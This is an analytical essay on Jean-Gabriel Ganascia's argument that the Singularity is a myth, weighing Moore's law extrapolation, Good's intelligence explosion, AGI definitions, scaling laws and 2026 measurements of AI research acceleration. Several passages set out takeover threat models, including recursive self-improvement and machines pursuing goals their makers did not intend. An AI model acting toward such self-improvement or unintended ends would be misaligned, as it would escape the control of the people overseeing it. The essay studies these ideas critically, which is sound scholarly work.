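# Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's critique of exponential extrapolation and strong AI

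## Ganascia and the Singularity he disputes

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (born 1955) is a French computer scientist and philosopher who argues that the predicted takeover by superhuman machines is a myth without scientific support. He studied philosophy at Paris I University, then wrote two theses at Orsay. The first, in 1983, was on knowledge-based systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules written by people. The second, in 1987, was on machine learning, in which a program improves with data or experience. He became a professor in 1988 at what is now Sorbonne University. Polytechnique Insights' *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia* lists him as professor emeritus there and a current researcher at LIP6, the university's computer science laboratory. He works on machine learning and on computational ethics, which tries to model moral reasoning in a program. From 2016 to 2021 he chaired the ethics committee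 of the CNRS, France's national research centre.

Ganascia makes his case mainly in a short book, *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), whose subtitle asks whether we should fear artificial intelligence. It won the Roberval prize, and the profile by Sorbonne University's AI centre, SCAI's *GANASCIA Jean-Gabriel*, lists translations into Japanese, Portuguese, Korean and Arabic, but none into English. English readers can find the argument in the article he wrote for the UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He also gave two interviews, La Réserve Magazine's *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, which discusses the book, and Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?*, from October 2024. Leroux and Larivée (2025) draw on the book throughout *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, and the neuroscientist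 Yehezkel Ben-Ari reviewed it in Le blog de Benari's *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers* (2017).

Ganascia uses "myth" partly in its old sense. In the UNESCO article he traces the idea of an intelligent artificial rival back to legends such as the golem, a figure in Jewish folklore that comes to life, and he told La Réserve Magazine that he sees in it the ancestral story of the creature turning against its creator. According to Ben-Ari, he also compares it to the monotheistic religions and their promise of a better world. Leroux and Larivée report his guesses that the story spreads because people have a taste for excess and because technology companies gain publicity and political advantage from it. A forecast can still come true even if it resembles a legend and suits the people who repeat it, so his case has to rest on what he says about the technical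 steps behind the forecast.

### The Singularity and its versions

The Singularity is a predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and technical change escapes human control or foresight. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at x = 0. John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply it to technology, in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. Few people now use it in the literal mathematical sense. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes it as a point where our models break. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, divides the idea into acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, which is machine intelligence far above the human level in nearly every field. Writers emphasize these parts quite differently, so an objection Ganascia makes to one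 version of the Singularity can leave another unaffected.

The oldest worked-out argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

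Whether self-improving machines produce an intelligence explosion depends on how much each one improves on the last. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first improvement. *AGI Safety Literature Review* accordingly states that, once machines reach some critical level of skill at improving themselves, an explosion may follow if the pace of improvement rises. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, who attacks the argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), asks why the human level should be the critical one. Walsh doubted only the explosion and still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. Ganascia doubts both.

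Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name and much of its drama in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. *Silicon Valley* (2010) lists the routes to superhuman intelligence that he allowed for: computers might become more intelligent than people, a network of computers might "wake up", or people might connect themselves to computers or alter the biology of their own brains. Only some of these involve a machine that is separate from humanity and competes with it. Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, hence the date of 2023 that Ganascia holds against him. The essay also gives a wider range, from 2005 to 2030.

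Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each stage of evolution, first biological and then technical, builds on the products of the one before, so progress speeds up exponentially. Ben-Ari's list of milestones, taken from Kurzweil, runs from the first life through the Cambrian explosion, primates, cities and the industrial revolution to the personal computer. Kurzweil treats Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as the most recent part of this curve. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed the trend in 1965.

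Kurzweil gets from the trend to a date by exponential extrapolation, which assumes that a quantity will keep doubling at its past rate. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 2^(t/2) in t years, which is 32 after one decade, about 1,000 after two decades and about a million after four. Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045. He has not moved the nearer date much. According to a Swiss university's page, USI's *AI Singularity* (2024), in December 2024 he expected human-level AI in just over five years. He looks forward to the Singularity because he thinks people will merge with their machines and multiply their own intelligence.

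In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom is much more cautious about dates and more worried about outcomes. He considers several ways an intellect far beyond our own could arise, and asks what it would do with a badly chosen goal. His version dominates the current debate. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) finds that two widely read warnings of 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rest on the same chain of reasoning from Good and Bostrom. That chain, which does not include Moore's law, runs from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment, meaning that the machine pursues ends its makers did not intend and people die as a result.

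### Ganascia's own distinctions

Ganascia complained to Visionary Marketing that people use three of these terms as if they were interchangeable. The Singularity, as he describes it, is an idea from the 1950s about a turn in history. Machines become as powerful as humans and then take over, and humanity either disappears or submits. In a variant, people graft themselves onto machines or upload their consciousness into computers, to live on in robot bodies. (He wrote a novel on that theme, under the name Gabriel Naëj, about a young man whose mother has arranged to return after her death as a robot.)

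Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to perform the full range of human intellectual tasks. Ganascia describes it as the hope that, since current techniques already imitate some human cognitive functions, they will one day imitate all of them. AGI does not involve mind uploading. He calls it a gateway to superintelligence, which he associates with Bostrom and with the time when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence.

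The three ideas depend on one another. According to Ganascia, the idea of the Singularity has always rested on the assumption that a general intelligence exists and that machines could emulate every cognitive capacity. Anyone who rejects AGI must therefore also reject the machine-led Singularity, but it is possible to reject the Singularity, as Walsh does, and still expect AGI. Ganascia takes the more demanding position of rejecting both.

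It is less clear than it seems how much Ganascia rejects. In the UNESCO Courier, he uses the name "artificial intelligence" only for a scientific discipline, founded at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, that simulates separate mental functions on machines and tests the results. He and others call this weak AI. He writes that its founding conjecture was that people can describe every cognitive function, including scientific discovery and artistic creativity, precisely enough to program a computer to reproduce it. He considers that conjecture neither refuted nor proved, and "full of potential". He uses "strong AI", a term the philosopher John Searle coined for a different claim, to mean the project of building a machine with general intelligence. He attributes that project to a fertile imagination fed by science fiction.

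A machine that reproduced every cognitive function would already do what most people now require of AGI. Ganascia seems to accept this. He told Visionary Marketing that machines may well emulate each cognitive capacity better than humans do, but that they would still not be more intelligent than us, "since they have no consciousness". Part of his disagreement with believers in AGI is therefore about the meaning of the word "intelligence", and progress in what machines can do would not settle that part.

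### The premises under attack

Ganascia does not set out his opponents' reasoning as a numbered proof. His objections fall, though, on three claims that together lead from today's chips to a machine takeover:

1. Chips will keep improving exponentially, and computing power, the number of operations a computer can carry out in a given time, will grow with them.
2. Enough computing power will yield general intelligence.
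3. A machine with general intelligence will act on a will of its own.

Of the four writers above, Vinge comes closest to holding all of these views. He based his thirty-year forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Kurzweil also relies heavily on growth in computing power, but he expects humans to merge with machines rather than machines to revolt. Bostrom's argument doesn't require machines to have a will in Ganascia's sense, because a machine that single-mindedly pursues a goal people gave it can already be dangerous.

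Critics other than Ganascia also dispute the step from computing power to intelligence. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) grants that the Singularity can seem to follow logically from rising computing power. But it points out that Moore's law describes hardware, and that efficient computing, though necessary for modern learning programs, does not seem sufficient for a Singularity. Leroux and Larivée similarly criticize advocates who conflate computing power, intelligence, morality and consciousness.

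The claim about will matters most to Ganascia. He accepts that machines have technical autonomy, the ability to go from taking in information to making a decision without human involvement, but not moral autonomy, the ability to set their own ends. He therefore concludes in the UNESCO Courier that machines "pose no existential threat to humanity". He told La Réserve Magazine that he does not believe there will be a sudden, dramatic moment when machines seize power, and that the dangers he takes seriously are political and come from the people who own the technology.

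*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) separates weak sceptics, who share the interest in long-range forecasting but dispute the rates or the models, from strong sceptics, who think nobody can make such forecasts meaningfully or that nearer-term ones deserve priority. Ganascia sounds like a strong sceptic when he says that "there is no determinism with regard to machines". But in the same sentence he says that people will always keep power over decisions, which is itself a long-range forecast and needs its own support.

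Good's argument, meanwhile, does not use the claim about chips at all. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), sets the ordinary extrapolation of Moore's law beside an argument from Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky that brings out the difference. Suppose that a research team needs two years of work to double the speed of computers. Now let programs as able as the team, running on those same computers, take over. They achieve the first doubling in two years. They then run twice as fast, so their next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on:

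2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings would occur within four years, compared with only two on an ordinary exponential curve with the same starting rate. Hutter expects the laws of physics to stop the process before it reaches infinity, but the acceleration until then could still be enormous.

This version takes its starting rate from hardware. Good's version does not need that rate, because a machine that improves its own programs can become more capable on the chips it already has. Hardware could still play a smaller role in Good's argument, since building the first such machine may require a great deal of computing power. A halt in Moore's law would disrupt Kurzweil's timeline and perhaps delay Good's first machine, but it would not refute Good's argument about what happens afterwards.

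Ganascia knows the argument that machines could reach the Singularity by improving themselves. Leroux and Larivée cite his book for the scenario of an AI that creates ever more powerful AIs. When his interviewer at Visionary Marketing suggested that a machine might reprogram itself, he replied that this is exactly the definition of machine learning and nothing new, and that the question is whether the machine has a will. This does not answer Good, because Good's machine needs skill at designing machines, which it could have while working on a person's orders. To refute the argument, Ganascia would have to show that machines cannot become good enough at the design work, or that each round of improvement brings less than the one before.

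## Can Moore's law be projected into the future?

Any projection of Moore's law is very sensitive to the doubling period. With a period of d months, the growth factor over T months is 2^(T/d). Because d is in the exponent, a modest difference in d produces a very large difference in projected growth over a lifetime. Over 60 years, doubling every 24 months gives 2^30, or about a billionfold growth, and doubling every 18 months gives 2^40, or about a trillionfold.

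People have disagreed about the period by at least that much. CEA, the French atomic energy commission, recounts that Moore first expected the number of transistors, the tiny switches on a chip, to double every year. The stated period then became 18 months and, from 1995, two or even three years. Leroux and Larivée use two years. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, uses 18 months, but for the speed and capacity of computers rather than the number of transistors.

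| Doubling period | Doublings in 60 years | Growth in 60 years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 60 | about a billion billion | 10 years |
| 18 months | 40 | about a trillion | 15 years |
| 24 months | 30 | about a billion | 20 years |
| 36 months | 20 | about a million | 30 years |

The last column helps to explain why forecasters can feel confident about their dates. If Kurzweil has underestimated the computing power a machine needs to match a person by a factor of a thousand, a two-year doubling period delays his date by only 20 years. This calculation assumes that the doubling will continue, an assumption Ganascia disputes.

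### Why the doubling might stop

Nothing in physics requires the number of transistors to double. CEA calls Moore's law "parfaitement empirique" (entirely empirical), a regularity that people noticed and called a law. This objection is older than Ganascia's book. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann dismissed the line leading to the Singularity as a simple-minded extrapolation of an existing pattern. He granted that Moore's law had predicted the development of chips remarkably well, but he thought this was partly because manufacturers had adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it.

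Loeve (2020), in *La Loi de Moore, entre anticipation technologique et économie de la promesse*, asks whether Moore's law is an induction from past data, a self-fulfilling prophecy or a retrospective prediction. The answer affects how far anyone should trust the law, because an induction holds for as long as the causes behind the data persist, whereas a self-fulfilling prophecy holds for as long as manufacturers can pay to fulfil it. The changes in the law's stated period give some support to the retrospective reading, since a law is hard to refute if people can lengthen its period from one year to three.

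Nordmann's best example of careless projection involves devices that connect the brain to a computer. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute through such a device, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. But growth of twentyfold every four years would have given about 180,000 letters a minute by then, hundreds of times faster than anyone talks. Two data points cannot support such a forecast. Nordmann adds that the enthusiasts ignored what limits the speed, the great concentration a person needs to send each bit.

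Still, the general point about induction is not enough reason to expect the doubling to end; a critic also needs to identify a cause. Every forecast about technology assumes that some pattern will continue, including Ganascia's own forecast that people will always keep power over decisions. Anyone who refused to project Moore's law in 1975 because past patterns may not continue would have been wrong for decades.

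Limits on miniaturization are one reason Moore's law may not continue indefinitely. To fit twice as many transistors into the same area, engineers must shrink the width of each by a factor of √2, so 20 doublings shrink it about a thousandfold. A transistor one micrometre wide would end up about one nanometre wide, the width of roughly five silicon atoms. Problems arise well before transistors get that small. According to the French Académie des technologies (2022), physical limits have begun to slow the trend. It mentions leakage currents, which flow through a transistor even when it is off, and the difficulty of connecting billions of transistors.

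It is much harder to say when the end will come. Moore himself, in a line quoted by the French nanotechnology institute IEMN, said: "No exponential is forever: but forever can be delayed". CEA expected the law to hold until perhaps 2012. Nordmann wrote in 2008 that many people in the industry feared the end was near. Leroux and Larivée describe a dispute from 2022, in which the head of the chip designer Nvidia declared Moore's law over and the head of Intel, a few days later, declared it alive. They point out that both companies had a commercial interest in what they claimed. Nvidia specializes in chips that do many calculations in parallel, which can make up for slower miniaturization, and Intel wants investors to believe that it can go on shrinking components.

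Kurzweil accepts that any particular technology eventually reaches its limits, but he argues that whenever one approaches a barrier, people invent another that gets past it. Computing was already becoming cheaper before chips, as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. On this view, Moore's law is one stretch of a longer curve, and the next stretch would begin when miniaturization ends.

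*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a chapter written against Kurzweil's book, denies that there are any true exponentials in the long run. There are only S-curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, then level off at a ceiling. In the standard version, a quantity x with ceiling K grows at the rate

r · x · (1 − x/K).

When x is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth looks exponential. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of the full exponential rate, although fewer than seven more doublings would take it to that ceiling. Kevin Kenny, a reader who commented on Felten's post, concluded that the turning point is nearly impossible to predict from the curve until one has almost reached it.

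Kurzweil can accept the S-curves too, because a series of them, each starting as the previous one flattens, can add up to something close to an exponential. But his forecast then depends on the next technology arriving in time and being good enough, and a handful of past successions is weak evidence that it will. Nordmann complained that chip makers wondered nervously whether nanotechnology could extend Moore's law, while believers in the Singularity assumed it would. Physical limits are therefore a good objection to projecting the transistor count indefinitely, but a weaker one to projecting computing power, which engineers can raise in other ways.

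### Evolution as evidence

Kurzweil also makes the record look more substantial by extending the curve back through human history to the first living things. He reasons that if progress has sped up for billions of years, through many changes of mechanism, one more change should not stop it.

Ben-Ari, in his review of Ganascia's book, objects that this history leaves out the mass extinctions. He dates them to about 445, 370, 250, 200 and 66 million years ago, with a sixth 13,000 years ago, and remarks that even a schoolchild would notice that they do not fit an exponential function. This objection, as stated, does not fully address Kurzweil's claim, because the curve tracks when new milestones arrive, not how many species are alive. An extinction can hasten a milestone, as when the loss of the large dinosaurs left room for mammals. Ben-Ari's objection that Kurzweil ignores outside causes is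 stronger. Wars, famines and a changing climate can interrupt a trend however long it has lasted, and the law of accelerating returns does not account for them.

The choice of milestones is a more serious problem for Kurzweil. People know far more about recent centuries than about remote ages, so almost any list of milestones will become more crowded towards the present. Nordmann chose different milestones and got a different result. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics arrive, and in those years child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less progress than she had. His list is as personal as Kurzweil's, and he made it long before today's AI, but it shows that a tally of inventions cannot establish a rate of acceleration.

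### A smooth curve and a sudden break

Leroux and Larivée also accuse believers in the Singularity of contradicting themselves. To set a date, believers assume that Moore's law will continue, yet they expect a sudden break in history on that date. Leroux and Larivée's article builds on Ganascia's book, but they make this argument themselves rather than attributing it to him.

The continuity and the break don't contradict each other if they concern different things. Someone who heats water steadily can predict from the smooth rise in temperature when it will abruptly start to boil. Marcelo Lima, another of Felten's commenters, similarly describes the Singularity as the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and can go on to build ever more intelligent machines, however fast or slow the growth that brought them there. The number of transistors could rise smoothly through that point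 while the way people do research changed completely.

But we know the boiling point of water from experiments, not from the thermometer's steady rise. Felten's post helps to show why the same holds here. Exponential growth, he notes, is very common: an economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and nobody expects that alone to produce strange behaviour. Kenny added that an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, because moving along it multiplies every value by the same factor. The "knee" where the line seems to shoot upwards depends only on the scale of the axes. So anyone who believes in the threshold needs a separate reason to think that it exists, and a separate estimate of where it lies, before Moore's law can help to date it.

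A curve can have a special moment of its own if the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, as in Solomonoff and Yudkowsky's argument. Felten knows of no theoretical basis for expecting this, and he says that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments, saying that human population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and then 1%. He accepted that growth rates cannot rise for ever, but argued that if they rose far above today's, most people would call that a singularity even if no quantity became infinite.

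Ganascia is right that 2023 passed without a Singularity, but this is weaker evidence against Vinge than it sounds, because Vinge predicted that the means of creating superhuman intelligence would exist by then, with the upheaval to follow. Leroux and Larivée write that he later corrected the date to 2030, but his 1993 essay already gave that year as the outer limit, and it is still four years away. Even if he underestimated the necessary hardware tenfold, a two-year doubling period would delay his forecast by less than seven years. The same excuse could be made after every missed date, which is a good reason to hold Vinge to the outer limit he set himself.

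### The newer curve

Forecasters now argue less about transistors than about the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They then calculated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

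The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year (2^(12/3.6)).

The objection from induction is stronger here than for Moore's law, because the record is only a few years long and the rate has already changed. METR's earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. Starting from 27 hours, two years of growth at the older rate gives about 290 hours, while the newer rate gives about 2,700, which is more than a year of full-time work. So far, though, growth has sped up, which counts against the sceptics. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted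 that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable part of spending on computing power. That slowdown had not happened by November 2026.

Task length has no physical limit comparable to the size of a silicon atom, so the physical objection does not carry over directly. Extrapolating AI progress instead raises a measurement problem that hardly arises for Moore's law, because a transistor count means the same thing at every point on the curve, while ability has no unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling AI progress exponential requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. The horizon certainly grows exponentially in hours, but going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task may demand more or less new ability than going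 from 100 hours to 200. If each doubling took the same amount of extra ability, the same data would show ability rising in a straight line.

The choice of tasks also matters, because METR needs tasks it can score and real work is often vaguer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longest tasks pose a further difficulty, because METR partly relies on estimates of how long a person would need. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, had already warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete.

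Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections of the curve with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. If he is right, success on METR's tasks overstates both how good AI is at ordinary work and how fast it is improving. However, he estimates the models' METR horizons from a broader index of benchmark scores instead of using METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

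A doubling time that keeps getting shorter because AI is doing the research would matter most for the Singularity. A fall from seven months to 3.6 is a step in that direction, but a single fall could equally leave progress on a steeper exponential. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's study of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. In the study itself, *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence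 METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

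## Does more computing power lead to general intelligence?

Even if computing power keeps growing, the Singularity still requires that growth to produce a machine with general intelligence. Ganascia's doubts start from his distinction between AI as a scientific discipline and strong AI, the project of building such a machine. In 2018 he wrote in the UNESCO Courier that "at least for now" strong AI belongs to the imagination, because no experiments or observations support it. Later evidence could overturn that claim. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, has since expressed similar doubts, telling Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term, though not an absurd one.

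### What "strong AI" means

In 1980, John Searle distinguished weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, from strong AI, the view that a computer running the right program has a mind and literally understands things. He argued against strong AI with the Chinese room thought experiment, which Leroux and Larivée retell. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions for handling them. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the book to send back correct answers without understanding a word.

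The answers in the thought experiment are correct, so it allows that a machine might perform as well as someone who understands. Such a machine could do every intellectual task that people do, and so count as AGI, even if Searle was right that it understands nothing, and a computer with the mind of a mouse would prove Searle wrong without coming anywhere near AGI. Searle's argument therefore has no bearing on whether anyone can build AGI, which is what Ganascia means by "strong AI". Leroux and Larivée miss this when they use the Chinese room to explain the limits on what AI can do. They also use "strong AI" in another sense, to mean an AI that goes on learning indefinitely without human help.

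As Ganascia uses the terms, the discipline and the project are closer than he suggests. If the 1956 conjecture is true, people can describe every mental function precisely enough to program it, so someone could write a program for each intellectual task that people do. One machine could then do all these tasks, because a computer can hold many programs, and choosing between them or combining them is itself a mental function that could be programmed. Ganascia therefore cannot call the conjecture open and also rule AGI out. He can only say that nobody has yet shown AGI to be possible, which is roughly what he wrote in 2018.

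The conjecture is also stronger than AGI requires. Engineers built today's chatbots by running a learning procedure on enormous amounts of text, without describing language precisely enough to program it directly. Ganascia finds this exciting. He told Visionary Marketing that people used to think of language as mainly a matter of grammar, syntax and vocabulary, and that "just a few probabilities" turn out to be enough to reproduce it. Machines could acquire every human ability this way even if people still couldn't describe how those abilities work.

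### Can intelligence be general?

In October 2024 the same interviewer asked Ganascia whether he was prepared to change his mind about AGI. "Absolutely not!" he replied. He argued that intelligence is a set of abilities, citing the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that people have several distinct intelligences. He added that brain imaging shows different areas at work in different people, depending on their upbringing and genes. He concluded that intelligence "cannot be general, since it varies for each individual".

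In *Les concepts clés de l'IA*, a text for an online course, Ganascia separates four senses of the word "intelligence": the mind as a whole, ingenuity, information (as in "intelligence service"), and the set of mental faculties that psychologists began to study experimentally in the late nineteenth century. AI researchers simulate these faculties. IQ relates partly to ingenuity, and he thinks it has no solid foundation because the mental faculties are not correlated with one another. For example, a pupil who is good at mathematics is not necessarily good at translation.

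The evidence is against him here. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and psychologists have found the same pattern in mental tests ever since. The pattern leaves room for many exceptions. For example, scores in mathematics and translation might follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Pupils who scored two standard deviations above the mean in mathematics, roughly the top 2%, would then average one standard deviation above the mean in translation, but about one in eight of them would score below the mean. Ganascia's example is therefore realistic, but it does not show that the two abilities are unrelated. Gardner's own objection, that standard tests measure mainly verbal and logical skill, is better, because a wider range of tests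 might well weaken the correlations.

Even if Ganascia were right about the correlations, his conclusion would not follow. The word "general" in AGI describes the range of tasks that one system can do. Systems can each have a wide range and still differ in what they do best, as family doctors do. AGI also does not depend on Spearman's result. Correlations between people's scores describe how people differ, and an engineer building a machine with many abilities does not need those abilities to be correlated in humans. If Gardner is right that people have several separate intelligences, one machine could still have all of them.

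The plurality of intelligence is a better argument against another idea Ganascia attributes to believers in AGI, that there is a way of "deciphering intelligence" that would open up infinite possibilities. If intelligence is a collection of unrelated abilities, no single resource or method should improve them all, and engineers would have to work on each one separately. Language models provide a test of that prediction.

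### What computing power buys

Leroux and Larivée deny that computing power alone could lead to general intelligence. They write that its exponential growth would make data processing more efficient but not more intelligent, because a purely quantitative increase creates no new properties. They cite Ganascia's book for the claim that a machine generates no knowledge and only processes what people already know, as when an AI detects cancer on an X-ray.

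This is true of a program that performs a fixed calculation. A pocket calculator that ran a million times faster would give the same sums sooner. But many programs give better answers when they can do more work. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not use machine learning, and its speed helped it look further ahead and find better moves. In machine learning, engineers also use computing power to create the program itself, and a longer training run can produce a program with abilities that a shorter one lacks. Ganascia acknowledges this when he credits more powerful machines with making deep learning practical since 2010. Leroux and Larivée report that later versions of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go, learned chess, shogi and Atari video games without prior instructions. That is hard to reconcile with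 their statement that everything AI produces comes from human competence.

Researchers have measured part of what computing power buys. Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and his colleagues did so in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Kaplan and his colleagues found that loss L falls as a power of the computing power C that engineers spend on training, provided they divide it well between a larger model and more data:

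L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11% (a factor of 10^(−0.05)). Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. If companies had relied on Moore's law alone, with a doubling every two years, those 20 doublings would have taken 40 years. They have moved faster by buying more chips and finding better methods.

The law shows that more computing power reliably improves prediction, with steeply diminishing returns, but it does not describe what a model with a given loss can do. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's loss and its abilities are closely connected. He writes that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He suggests that a measure based on perplexity,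 another way of expressing loss, could serve as a "shared benchmark for general intelligence" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If he is right, a single process improves many abilities at once, which we should not expect on Ganascia's view of intelligence.

Pachocki's measure leaves out a good deal, however. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that the loss after this first stage of training does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn among other things to write code and solve scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives figures for four OpenAI models:

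| Model | Loss after the first stage | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best, yet it scores 12 points below o3. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 15 points. Davidmanheim points out that loss is also hard to compare between companies, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. The differences in score show that how engineers use computing power matters, as well as how much they have. They are not evidence against computing power itself, since reinforcement learning also uses a great deal of it.

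Kaplan goes further and writes that better methods, or algorithmic progress, have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. OpenAI's record is also hard to explain by chips alone. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A steady doubling of transistors cannot produce such a sudden change, but bigger training budgets or better methods could.

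This partly supports Ganascia's position. Growth in computing power does not automatically produce intelligence, so nobody can predict the date of AGI from trends in chips alone. But if better methods account for most of the progress, a slowdown in chips, the focus of much of the debate about Moore's law, would do less to stop it.

Computing power also comes back in by another route, because researchers need it to find the better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

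software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

Doubling labour alone, whether human or AI, speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the speed, a laboratory must double both its labour and its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased its computing power for experiments in step with AI's contribution, AI itself explains less than half of the company's recent acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. Under this model, Kaplan's remark that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research is compatible with his finding about algorithms.

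### The evidence of 2026

In his course text, written after 2022, Ganascia describes chatbots as parrots that repeat what others have said and string together commonplaces, and he says flatly that they do not reason. That description no longer fits the best systems. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* recounts that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 160 years, so Claude had no existing proof to repeat.

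The proof also refutes Leroux and Larivée's claim that AI cannot produce anything beyond the knowledge people give it. The example leaves open their separate claim that AI makes no scientific progress on its own, because Alpöge also worked on the problem. Scientific discovery was one of the functions in the 1956 conjecture, so this success supports Ganascia's discipline and is less embarrassing for him than it looks.

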